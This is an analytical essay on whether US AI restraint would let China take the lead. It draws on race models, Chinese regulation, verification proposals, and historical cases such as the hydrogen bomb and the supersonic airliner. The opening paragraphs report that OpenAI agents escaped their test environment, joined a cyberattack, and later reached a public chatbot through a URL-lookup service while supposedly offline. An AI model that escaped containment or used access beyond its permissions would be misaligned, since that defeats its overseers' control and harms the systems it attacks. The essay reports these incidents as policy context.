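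OpenAI's pauses in training were voluntary and followed accidents. In July, thousands of its agents escaped from their test environment, and hundreds joined the attack on Hugging Face. The company then stopped training for two weeks, according to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*. The pause covered only part of its training (ABC News, *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack*, 2026). Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI also shifted resources towards safety.

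On September 20, despite the new security measures, an agent that should have been offline found a way to send questions to a public chatbot through the service that looks up web addresses. OpenAI announced its second pause five days later. On October 23 it said that training had resumed with tighter security and no internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI's frontier training was therefore paused for about half the time between late July and late October. Parrack counts the cancelled release among OpenAI's setbacks, but its effect is harder to measure in days.

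No one can tell from public measures whether these interruptions reduced the American lead. The best models gain about 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, so nineteen days of progress is about 0.7 points and five weeks is about 1.3. Both are smaller than the four-point uncertainty in Kimi K3's score. An index based on release dates would not register Anthropic's interruption, because Fable 5 was already out.

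The gap that Bloomberg Intelligence measures halved between June and October, when OpenAI had its troubles, but new Chinese models may explain that, and other American laboratories kept working during OpenAI's pauses. The day after OpenAI announced its second pause, President Trump said that the United States was "leading China by a lot" (quoted in Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

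A loss can be real even when it is too small to detect. If all American laboratories had stopped for five weeks, they would have lost about a seventh of an eight-month lead. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it expects to "hit pause" again, and each pause would add to the loss. The interruptions show that one leading company can stop for a month without an obvious change in which country leads. They provide much less evidence about a national halt, because no other American company could then fill the gap.

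### Can rules speed an industry up?

Supporters of regulation often say that rules make people trust AI, and that people will use it more if they trust it. The survey evidence for this is mixed. *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Gillespie et al., 2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Seventy percent thought AI regulation was necessary. But 66% used AI regularly and only 46% were willing to trust it, so many people use AI without trusting it.

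Research on American hospitals is more useful because it measured what organisations did. *Privacy Protection and Technology Diffusion* (Miller and Tucker, 2009) compared states with and without medical privacy laws and found that the laws reduced hospitals' adoption of electronic records by about a quarter. Electronic records are useful in large part because hospitals can exchange them, and the laws made that harder.

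Adjerid and colleagues (2016) later found a case in which regulation helped networks that let hospitals share patient data. Privacy laws alone held these networks back, but laws that required patients' consent promoted them in states that also offered financial incentives. Trust can therefore increase adoption, but in the hospital studies it did so only alongside government incentives. Neither result concerns how fast companies build frontier models.

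Rules can also make companies invent things. Calel and Dechezleprêtre (2016) compared firms in the EU's carbon market with similar firms outside it and found that the market raised low-carbon patenting by as much as 10% without reducing other patents. An AI safety rule might increase safety research in the same way. That would be valuable, but it wouldn't necessarily produce better models sooner.

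A rule could save more time than it takes by preventing accidents. OpenAI's two pauses lasted six to seven weeks in total, while a rule that raises training costs by 2% delays a developer by about three to six days. A rule that delayed OpenAI by six days would have saved that much time on average if it had made those pauses about 13 percentage points less likely. But SB 53 was in force throughout 2026 and did not prevent the July attack, and the security measures that OpenAI added in August did not prevent the escape in September. A more effective rule would probably have to set specific security requirements, and it would cost more than one that only makes companies publish their plans.

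There is less evidence that preventing accidents also prevents harsher rules. OpenAI's accidents increased pressure from lawmakers, but Condon reports that Trump still said the United States would not be "putting on brakes". The order against Anthropic was much harsher than a reporting rule, and it came after researchers found a weakness in the company's safeguards but before anyone had reported harm.

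## Whether China would go ahead regardless

A rule that slows American developers gives China the lead only if Chinese developers keep going. People who say "if we don't do it, China will" usually assume they will, but there are three possibilities. China might proceed at the same pace whatever the United States does. It might follow the United States, speeding up or slowing down as American developers do. Or it might hold back if the United States did.

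The table gives invented payoffs for the United States under each possibility. The payoff is zero if both countries develop AI as fast as they can.

| What China does | The US holds back whatever China does | The US holds back only if China does |
|---|---|---|
| Proceeds regardless | −4 | 0 |
| Follows the United States | 1 | 0 |
| Holds back if the United States does | 3 | 3 |

If China would go ahead regardless, the United States would lose its lead by slowing down unilaterally. It would lose nothing by offering to slow down if China does too, because China would decline and American developers would carry on. If China's progress depends on copying American work, a moderate unilateral slowdown would slow both countries and keep the United States ahead. A conditional offer would achieve nothing in this case, because Chinese developers would slow down only if they had less to copy and would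 never agree to slow down. If China would hold back in return for American restraint, either policy would bring the full benefit.

With these payoffs, unilateral restraint is the better policy only if China is more than four times as likely to follow as to proceed regardless. Suppose the chances are 40% that it proceeds, 40% that it follows and 20% that it holds back. The expected payoff is then −0.6 for unilateral restraint and 0.6 for conditional restraint. But the −4 applies to a halt long enough to lose the lead. A reporting rule that causes a six-day delay puts much less at risk, so it can make sense even if China is likely to proceed.

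How long a leader could halt before China catches up depends on how much China copies. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models a follower that advances partly through its own research and partly by closing a fixed fraction of the gap each month, so it copies less as the gap shrinks. Gan assumes that a country six months behind would need 12 months to catch a leader that stopped, which implies that about 81% of the follower's progress initially comes from copying. Nobody has measured the real share. If it is lower for Chinese developers, they would catch up sooner.

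### Models of a careless race

A country that goes ahead can still choose how many precautions to take. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition affects that choice. In the model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

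A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At an enmity of 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The size of the lead matters most directly when every team knows how capable the others are. If the best team leads the next by Δ, it chooses

*s* = Δ / *e*, up to a maximum of 1.

At that level of safety, the second team would have to take too much risk to overtake the leading team. If enmity is 1, a lead of 0.5 lets the leading team take half of all possible precautions, and a team with no lead takes none. If enmity is 0.5, the same lead allows complete safety.

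This supports Dario Amodei's view that a lead leaves room for caution, but it also shows that enmity can reduce that room. If export controls raise the American lead from 0.3 to 0.4 but also raise enmity from 0.5 to 0.8, safety falls from 0.6 to 0.5.

The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Race | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
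|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

More competitors usually make the race more dangerous. The race is safer when there is less enmity between teams. It is also safer when their capabilities vary more (a higher μ), because a team then gains less by skimping on precautions. Surprisingly, teams are most careful when they know nothing about anyone's progress, including their own. A team that learns it is weak, or only just ahead, has a reason to take more risks. American developers could therefore become less careful if they hear that China is two weeks behind, even if the news is wrong.

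The model makes the strong assumptions that there is one race with one winner and that the teams can't watch each other and adjust as they go. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model also assumes a disaster is equally bad for every team. An enmity of 1 is also extreme if the disaster might be human extinction, since few people would consider a Chinese lead as bad as extinction.

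Later models changed some of these assumptions. *To regulate or not* (2019) assumes that the risk falls on the player who ignores safety. That assumption fits a company whose faulty product ruins its own business better than it fits an AI that escapes everyone's control.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two AI firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Danger arises when the most advanced AI exceeds a safety threshold, which rises steadily as safety research advances. A disaster would end both firms' profits. When the danger is low, both firms race. When it is high, racing is no longer stable, and self-interested firms can slow down without a government making them. In between, either pattern can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

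Their model gives the opposite result about information. If a firm can hide its best AI model for a while, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so a mutual slowdown is harder to sustain. Knowing a rival's progress is therefore dangerous if each side can use it only to decide how much risk to take, but useful if each can slow down in response to the other's restraint.

In this model's stable slowdown, a firm that is behind keeps racing, while the leader goes some distance past the safety threshold and then waits for its rival or safety research to catch up. Firms pause together only when they are level. If governments behaved this way, China would stop only after catching up, which the US government would not like.

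*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) paired participants who chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the game would end. Those who fell behind took more risks. Governments may behave differently from volunteers in an experiment, but the result suggests that a larger American lead could make Chinese developers less careful.

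Unilateral restraint also looks weak in a model of competing companies. In Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), three racing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming for AI research to AI that outperforms human experts in every field. A common limit on research lengthens this to 69 months and cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 4%. If only one laboratory adopts the limit, the others slow down only partly, so most of the benefit is lost. The 75% is an assumption and the other figures depend on it, but the comparison suggests why a mutual limit could be much more effective than a unilateral one.

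### How China regulates AI

China already restrains its own AI companies, in some respects more than the United States does. AI services open to the public must pass a government security review and register before launch (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). These requirements come from the Interim Measures on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023. By the end of 2024, the Cyberspace Administration of China had registered 302 services. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated text, images, sound and video, visibly and in the file's metadata.

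China does regulate AI, then, but its rules are mostly about content. The 2023 measures require AI output to reflect "core socialist values" and forbid material that incites people to overthrow the state. A 2024 technical standard for the reviews lists 31 risks, including subversion, discrimination and copyright infringement, and has companies test their models with a bank of at least 2,000 questions. Such a test can show whether a chatbot will criticise the Communist Party, but it gives little information about whether a model could disable a power grid or escape its developers' control.

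The measures also exempt models that aren't offered to the Chinese public, so a company can train a dangerous model and use it internally without a review. California's SB 53, by contrast, covers risks from internal use. Chinese rules can delay a product, but they don't restrict the training that determines who leads.

China enforces its content rules for AI. In 2025 the Cyberspace Administration reported acting against more than 3,500 AI products in the first phase of a campaign against misuse. China's rules on losing control of AI are much weaker. The governance framework it released in September 2026 identifies "loss of control" as a core risk and focuses on autonomous agents and robots, but Martin stresses that the framework is guidance, not law.

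That may change. On November 3, 2026, China's economic planning agency announced that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, the Chinese news site ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"*. This promise warrants caution because the State Council, China's cabinet, listed a draft AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, then dropped it from the 2025 plan. A law relevant to this question would cover models before release and let a regulator stop a training run. The promised "safety standards" could mean that, or just more tests of chatbots' answers.

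### What Chinese officials fear

China's leaders have begun to warn about dangers that also worry American safety researchers. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, who runs the country's main spy agency, published an essay on six risks of AI that named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. He did not accuse anyone of using them against China. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* reports that Chinese policymakers had previously focused on more immediate dangers, such as deepfakes and the safety of children. Also in September, a small team in California said it had used AI to build a cyberattack that could compromise millions of accounts on WeChat, China's dominant messaging app.

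Chen's first concern was political. He warned that hostile people could use AI to spread rumours cheaply and in large quantities, threatening the Communist Party's rule. This kind of fear leads to more censorship and surveillance, not slower training. Fear of American models that can hack can even give China a reason to go faster, because it would want its own models to find the flaws in its systems before American models do.

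Chen called for a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks, according to *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (China Daily, 2026). But his essay also presents AI as an area where major powers compete. Chen calls innovation the driving force and security "the baseline requirement" (translation published by Cowhig, 2026, in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*). *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that Beijing was issuing these warnings while dismissing American appeals for a slowdown.

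The strongest statement came in November, in an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal. The essay warned that in an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals that conflict with people's expectations and threaten human survival, but it did not call for slowing down. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a blog post on the Chinese debate, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called the warning the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Some readers took the essay as the journal's own opinion and not a change of policy, and some understood the Chinese term as a looser "intelligence burst".

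These statements make it more likely that China would hold back if the United States did, because officials who fear losing control of AI have their own reason to want a limit. But they are weak evidence, since American executives have also warned for years that AI could cause extinction and have kept building stronger models.

### Superintelligence or applications

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that China doesn't yet seem determined to race to superintelligence. At least in public, it isn't acting or talking as if it were trying to get there before the United States. They also don't see the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that the story of such a race comes almost entirely from "US-associated actors", many in the technology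 industry.

They warn that Washington could provoke the race it fears. An American drive for superintelligence could lead to defeat, to war, or to humanity losing control of AI. China might join the race only because it believed the United States had already started. The race argument could then be false when an American politician first makes it, but become true because people in Beijing believed him.

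Official policy gives this view considerable support. The "AI Plus" plan of 2025 aims to spread AI through science, industry, consumer products, public services, government and international cooperation. Chen lists an "application-oriented approach" among the principles of Chinese AI policy. In its spending, the government also seems to favour self-reliance over the fastest route to a better model. The national AI fund it set up in early 2025 has 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion), while the chip fund it set up in 2024 has 344 billion yuan.

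The Chinese government's reluctance to let companies buy Nvidia's H200 chips is better evidence than the slogans, because it meant giving up computing power. A government that expected superintelligence within two years, and thought it would be decisive, would want the best available chips immediately. Whatever their reasons for holding back, Chinese officials were not treating every month as critical.

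The best opposing evidence comes from Chinese companies. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI only a starting point and superintelligence the ultimate goal. According to the blogger jacquesthibs, Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist considers AI that improves itself "a very plain idea". The blogger's impression is that Chinese companies have started to believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence, and that this could change quickly.

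A company can pursue AGI without a national plan. American laboratories did so for years before their government took much interest. The US government has no programme to build superintelligence either, although a congressional commission recommended one for AGI in 2024. If AI self-improvement works, a Chinese company that only wanted a better programming assistant might come close to superintelligence.

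Low spending is also ambiguous, because Chinese laboratories may have trained smaller models for lack of chips rather than lack of ambition. Chinese companies have requested millions of American chips, which suggests that many would expand if they could.

Chinese leaders seem to want AI mainly for its uses, while several leading Chinese companies want general intelligence and perhaps more. This makes a secret national rush to superintelligence less likely than American politicians often suggest. But it is much weaker evidence that China would slow down, because companies seeking profits and a government seeking productivity both have reasons to keep improving their models, even if neither is trying to win a race. Rendall and colleagues' case therefore supports an agreement not to build superintelligence more than it supports a unilateral American halt.

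### Beijing's answer to Amodei

Beijing treated Amodei's September essay mainly as a call for tighter controls on China. The commerce ministry called the essay proof that the United States was "pursuing technological hegemony in AI", Stan reported. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese commentator on technology policy, objected that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with China's open-source models.

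Other experts in Qi's article dismissed the idea of a slowdown. Ma Jihua, who follows the telecom industry, predicted that American companies would not slow down, because they each want the others to do so "while they keep running". A foreign ministry spokesman criticised fear-mongering and confrontation, but said that all parties should promote AI "for good and for all".

This was a rejection of Amodei's terms, which included new chip controls. It doesn't show how China would answer an offer without them. His terms have a drawback for Beijing because, if both countries froze their best models today, China would be promising to stay behind, probably while American export controls kept it short of chips. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably ask for something in return, such as access to chips or permission to catch up before the freeze.

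Each of those concessions would reduce the American lead, which Bessent sees as the reason China is willing to talk.

### The state of the talks

The US and Chinese governments are talking about AI, but not about how fast to develop it. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, they announced an AI dialogue and a channel for handling AI incidents. Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that the summit brought no major breakthroughs. Xinhua, the Chinese government's news agency, said in *Urgent: China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) that the dialogue was for exchanging views on "risks and benefits". The White House called it a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

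Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Trump said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails", and Bessent said they wanted humans to stay involved in military decisions. jacquesthibs found that China's account of the meeting was short and added little. Xi had already agreed with President Biden in 2024 that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

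An incident channel is useful even if both countries keep racing. If a swarm of American AI agents broke into Chinese systems, officials in Washington could explain that it was an accident before Beijing treated it as an attack. But none of the terms announced so far would stop either country from training a stronger model, so the talks are not yet evidence that China would hold back.

Rendall and colleagues suggest starting with cooperation on safety research. No government wants a rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share methods that would prevent it. During the Cold War, the United States similarly told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Neither side has to trust that the other has slowed down for this kind of cooperation to work. But some safety methods also make models more useful, and the two governments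 may disagree about which ones are harmless to share.

### What inspectors could check

Conditional restraint works only if the United States can tell whether China is complying. China might sign an agreement but continue in secret, and the United States might find out too late. With the payoffs in the first table, the agreement is still better than a race if the chance of this is below 3/7, or about 43%. That is a wide margin, but it depends on invented payoffs. If the United States' payoff from a Chinese breakthrough were −30 instead of −4, the chance would have to be below 9%.

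Large numbers of chips are the easiest thing to check. A data centre that trains frontier models uses a great deal of electricity and is hard to hide. Under Plan A, an AI Futures Project proposal that Gan examines, both countries would declare their computing power, and inspectors would count chips and audit data centres. Developers could train models only in audited facilities. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes a smaller first step, in which the United States and China tell each other where their major data centres are and how capable their internal models have become.

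Counting chips doesn't show whether they are used to serve customers or to train a new model, so inspectors would need computer records that companies and armed forces prefer to keep secret. Gan's calculations include the cost of monitoring but not the risk that inspections would expose such secrets. Amodei's proposed 60–90 day wait would be especially hard to verify between countries, because inspectors would have to know whether researchers were using a new model to help develop its successor.

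Research is even harder to monitor. A small team can discover a better algorithm without a large data centre, which may let others train a dangerous model with fewer chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers how an international authority could send inspectors to enforce limits on research as well as chips. Rendall and colleagues doubt that any limit could last forever, since better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence with widely available hardware. Countries outside an agreement could then become a problem too. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that China and the members of NATO would sign, but that other states with some ability to build frontier AI might not.

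A pause also becomes harder to sustain over time. Gan assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months while both countries stop improving their AI models. A country that broke the agreement later would have many more chips, so it could catch up with the best existing models faster. The follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 5.7 months after two years. In Gan's example, the catch-up time drops below 6.9 months after about 19 months, and the monitoring needed to deter cheating then costs more than the agreement is worth.

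Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the period to about 32 months, and verified safety research by both countries would extend it to about 25. Both are shorter than the five years that Plan A's pause is supposed to last. If monitoring cost twice as much, the agreement would not be worthwhile even at the start. The model is illustrative and its figures are not forecasts, but they give negotiators a reason to limit new chips as well as training, because the warning time would not shorten if the stock of chips stopped growing.

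Gan also finds that a follower six months behind the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12 if it had as much computing power as the leader. Deterring it from cheating would then take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The export controls that Beijing objects to would therefore also give the United States more time to respond if China broke an agreement.

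## Five earlier cases whose outcome is known

Nobody can yet check a forecast of what China will do, but for older technologies the rival's conduct is on record. Four questions help to compare them:

1. What did people say would happen if the United States held back?
2. Did the rival go ahead?
3. Would American restraint have changed what the rival did?
4. What did coming second cost, or what would it have cost?

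The last two questions often concern events that never happened, so the answers are partly historians' judgements.

### The hydrogen bomb, 1949–50

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and American officials secretly debated how to respond. One option was the hydrogen bomb, or "Super", in which an atomic bomb sets off nuclear fusion. They expected it to be 100 to 1,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

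In a memorandum of November 23, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) made the harm claim and the futility claim separately. They wrote that the situation "would be intolerable" if only the Soviet Union had the hydrogen bomb, and that an American decision not to develop it "will not prevent the development of such a weapon elsewhere". Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired Congress's atomic energy committee, went further in a letter to President Truman. He wrote that if the Soviets got the hydrogen bomb first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". He warned that Stalin might have one within three years, and put the American cost at only $200–300 million.

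The government's main scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee (1949), disagreed. Chaired by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, the committee advised against an all-out effort to build the weapon. Six of its members were not certain that the Soviets would have one within a decade, but their case didn't depend on Soviet restraint. They accepted that American work on the Super would not deter Soviet work, and argued that if the Soviets ever used one, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its atomic bombs as with a Super. They therefore disagreed with the Joint Chiefs mainly about how much harm coming second would do.

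McMahon thought this inconsistent. If the Super could do no more than existing bombs, he asked, why object to it in particular? One possible answer, based on his own figures, is that the Super would add more to the Soviet threat to the United States than to the American threat to the Soviet Union, because the Soviet Union had few atomic bombs. He calculated that 23 atomic bombs could destroy the same 150 square miles as one Super. Moscow covered about 120 square miles, so fewer than 20 could have destroyed it. He also conceded that critics saw only two or three Soviet targets big enough for a Super. *Development of a "Super" Bomb* (1949), the US Atomic Energy Commission's memorandum to Truman, noted that the United States might also be more vulnerable, because a ship could carry a very large bomb into a harbour.

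The commissioners split three to two against developing the weapon at that time. On January 31, 1950, Truman met three senior advisers for seven minutes. He asked whether the Russians could do it. They said yes, and he replied that in that case "we have no choice".

He was right that the Soviets would go ahead. A Soviet team had studied fusion weapons since 1946. In *The Race Accelerates* (1996), a history of the Soviet programme, German Goncharov reports that within four days of Truman's order, a high-level committee discussed how to speed up the work. A government decree followed on February 26. The timing suggests that the order added urgency to work already under way.

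American restraint would probably not have stopped the Soviet weapons program. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the weapons, wrote in his *Memoirs* (1990) that Stalin would have seen it as a trick or a sign of weakness. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), also doubted that Stalin would have reciprocated.

Restraint might still have delayed the Soviet weapon, as the sequence of tests suggests:

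| Date | Country | What it tested | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1952 | United States | "Mike", the first true hydrogen bomb design | 10 megatons |
| November 1952 | United States | "King", a very large atomic bomb | 0.5 megatons |
| August 1953 | Soviet Union | "Layer Cake", a bomb partly powered by fusion | 0.4 megatons |
| March 1954 | United States | "Bravo", a hydrogen bomb design suitable for aircraft | 15 megatons |
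| November 1955 | Soviet Union | Its first true hydrogen bomb | 1.6 megatons |

Whether the United States or the Soviet Union built the first hydrogen bomb depends on the definition. The American device, Mike, used liquid fuel and was far too bulky to be a practical weapon. The Soviet Layer Cake was less powerful but fitted in an aircraft, and it had 20 times the power of the Nagasaki bomb, according to *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* (Wellerstein and Geist, 2017).

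After the Mike test, Lavrenti Beria, the head of the Soviet project, ordered his scientists to "marshal every effort". Goncharov writes that Bravo then convinced them that an efficient design existed and that the Americans had found it. The Soviet scientists ruled out the approaches they knew had failed and worked out the key principle within weeks. They had been looking for such a design since before Mike, so they might well have found it without the American tests, but probably later.

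The physicist Herbert York tried to estimate how far restraint would have set the United States back in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975). In his worst plausible case, the United States gives up the Super but speeds up work on better atomic bombs, including ones boosted by a little fusion, and continues theoretical work on fusion weapons. It starts a crash programme only after it detects the Layer Cake in August 1953, and the Soviets still test a true hydrogen bomb in November 1955. York estimated that in that case the Americans would have tested theirs between September 1955 and April 1956, somewhere from two months before the Soviets to five months after. He thought it more likely that the Soviets, without the example of Mike, would have taken until 1957 or 1958 and still have come second.

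York argued that a gap of five months would hardly have mattered, because turning a tested design into a large arsenal takes years. The United States also had King and many more atomic bombs. Declassified figures put its stockpile at more than 1,100 warheads at the end of 1953, while outside estimates give the Soviet Union about 120. York had directed the Livermore laboratory, which the government founded to speed up work on the hydrogen bomb, so he was not instinctively opposed to the weapon. But his estimate holds only if American scientists would have repeated their breakthrough on schedule. Lewis Strauss, one of the two commissioners who had supported development, thought the Soviets would never have given the Americans time to do so.

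McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, reviewed the decision in The New York Review of Books in 1982. He found York convincing on the technology but not on the politics, because no president could have explained to voters why the Soviets had the weapon first. He thought Truman was right, given the choice as Truman's advisers presented it.

Bundy complained that they presented only two options. Two members of the advisory committee, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, had suggested inviting other countries to join a pledge not to develop the weapon. They thought the United States could very likely detect a test from a distance, so the pledge would not need inspectors. Bundy believed the pledge could have become a ban on hydrogen bomb tests that still allowed theoretical work. McMahon dismissed the idea as "a mere paper pledge" and saw little use in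 detecting a Soviet test if the United States was by then far behind. York's estimate is a partial answer to the second objection. Bundy didn't claim that Stalin would have agreed, but neither government asked the other.

Those who made the race argument were therefore right that unilateral restraint would not stop the Soviets, but they probably exaggerated the damage from coming second. The argument also led Truman's advisers to overlook conditional restraint.

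### Biological weapons, 1969

On November 25, 1969, President Nixon renounced biological weapons. He extended this to toxins in February 1970, and the United States destroyed its stockpile over the next three years but kept its research on defences. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* points out that the programme had just succeeded after 25 years of work, so Nixon gave up weapons that his scientists had shown to be practical.

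The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep an offensive biological weapons programme, according to Jonathan Tucker's *A Farewell to Germs* (2002), a history of Nixon's decision to end it. The argument for keeping it was that the Soviets might use such weapons and the United States would be unable to reply in kind. Nixon's advisers answered that the weapons were unpredictable and that nuclear weapons already deterred an attack. They also worried that an American programme would show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

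The rival, the Soviet Union, went ahead with its programme. Milton Leitenberg, a historian of that programme, told the US House of Representatives in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014) that Soviet leaders approved a massive expansion at the end of 1971. Their government signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned developing and producing such weapons, in April 1972. The treaty took effect in 1975, and the whole programme violated it from then on. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, from the Federation of American Scientists, calls the programme by far the largest and most sophisticated any nation has undertaken.

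Western governments learned much of this from defectors. The two most important, according to slides from the University of Maryland (2013), were Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the main research institutes and left in October 1989, and Ken Alibek, a deputy head of the civilian part of the programme, who left in 1992. President Yeltsin admitted that year that the programme had continued.

American restraint did not stop the Soviets, but it was a poor test of whether an honest example could have influenced them, because American intelligence had told them the restraint was fake. In their history of the Soviet programme, Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas found that double agents had given the Soviets false stories of a secret American programme that continued after 1969. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) quotes their view that this "may have led to the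 massive expansion" of the Soviet anthrax programme. The deception may help to explain why the Soviet programme grew, but not why it existed, since it began in the 1920s.

The treaty wasn't much of a test of conditional restraint either. An earlier British draft would have banned research and allowed on-site inspections, but the United States and the Soviet Union dropped both from the text they agreed on. A hydrogen bomb test would have been hard to hide, whereas an anthrax factory can look like a vaccine factory. The Soviets could sign the treaty, continue their weapons program and expect to get away with it, as they did for about fifteen years.

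Yet being second in biological weapons did not visibly harm the United States. The Soviet Union never attacked it with them, and there is no sign that they gave Moscow an advantage in any crisis. The deaths historians can most confidently attribute to the Soviet programme were those of Soviet citizens, after anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979. A team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson later counted at least 66 dead.

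Although no attack came, Soviet biological weapons might have killed millions of Americans if the two countries had fought a war. But an American biological arsenal would not have protected them from infection. It could have helped only by deterring an attack that thousands of nuclear warheads would not deter, or by giving the United States something to trade in negotiations. Neither benefit seems large enough to show that Nixon was wrong to give up the weapons, even though the Soviet Union did what a supporter of the race argument would have predicted.

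### The supersonic airliner, 1971

In the 1960s, the US government paid most of the cost of developing a supersonic airliner. Britain and France were building Concorde, and the Soviet Union was building the Tupolev Tu-144. Supporters said that winning the race would create up to 50,000 jobs and that losing would send "a fortune in airline dollars" overseas, according to Invention & Technology's *Going Nowhere Fast*. In his *Statement About House Approval of Funds for the Supersonic Transport Program*, President Nixon appealed to America's record of technological leadership.

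Airlines had ordered 122 of the supersonic planes, but Boeing's first design proved too heavy, and opponents objected to the noise, pollution and cost. On March 24, 1971, the Senate voted 51 to 46 against providing another $134 million. In May, it rejected a plan to revive the project by 58 to 37. Press' *S.S.T. Vote* (1971) reports that senators then approved about $155 million in compensation for the manufacturers and airlines, slightly more than the money they had refused in March. But according to Gizmodo Australia, getting two prototypes into the air would have cost another $500 million or more, before Boeing had sold a finished plane.

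The vote did not ban the airliner, so Boeing could have continued with private money. Its decision to stop was a sign that investors expected a loss. The case is therefore more useful for judging arguments for subsidies than arguments against safety rules.

Prototypes of both rivals, Concorde and the Tu-144, had flown before the vote, and both programs continued after it. The Tu-144 carried passengers for about seven months, in 1977 and 1978. Concorde flew passengers from 1976 to 2003, but only 14 aircraft entered airline service, all with the British and French national airlines. No American airline bought one, so the predicted flow of dollars overseas never happened. Invention & Technology's *The Other SSTs* concludes that Concorde never came close to paying for itself.

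American restraint didn't change the rivals' decision to build, but other American rules reduced what they gained from it. In 1973 the government banned civilian planes from flying supersonically over land, which ruled out fast flights between New York and Los Angeles. Fuel also became much more expensive that year. Concorde might have sold a little better without the ban, but its few seats and heavy fuel use would still have made it hard to run profitably.

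The end of the American project led to 7,500 layoffs, according to HistoryLink. But Boeing's workforce in the Seattle area fell by about 62,000 between 1967 and 1971, so the airliner accounts for at most about an eighth of the decline. The National Space Society's *The Space Shuttle Decision* attributes the company's layoffs to a wider slump in civil aviation.

Giving up its supersonic airliner may well have strengthened Boeing, despite a possible indirect loss. Building Concorde taught European companies to work together, and *The Other SSTs* describes it as an incubator for Airbus, which became Boeing's main competitor. But European governments would have paid for Concorde, and the companies would have gained that experience, whether or not Boeing built a rival. Airbus then took customers from Boeing with ordinary subsonic jets, and an American supersonic airliner would have absorbed money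 and engineers that Boeing could use to compete with those jets.

### Satellite exports, 1999

In the 1990s, American companies often launched commercial satellites on Chinese rockets because the launches were cheap. After several rockets failed, engineers from two American companies, Loral and Hughes, helped China find out why. A House committee led by Christopher Cox concluded that this help could also make Chinese missiles more reliable. Congress responded by moving commercial communications satellites to the list of weapons that need an export licence from the State Department. The change took effect in March 1999 and applied to sales to allies as well as to China.

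Manufacturers warned that customers would buy from Europe to avoid the delays and paperwork, and some did. The French company Alcatel Space and its successor sold satellites advertised as free of the American parts that would make a sale subject to the rules. In 2007, a Chinese rocket launched one of these satellites, ChinaSat 6B, for a Chinese operator.

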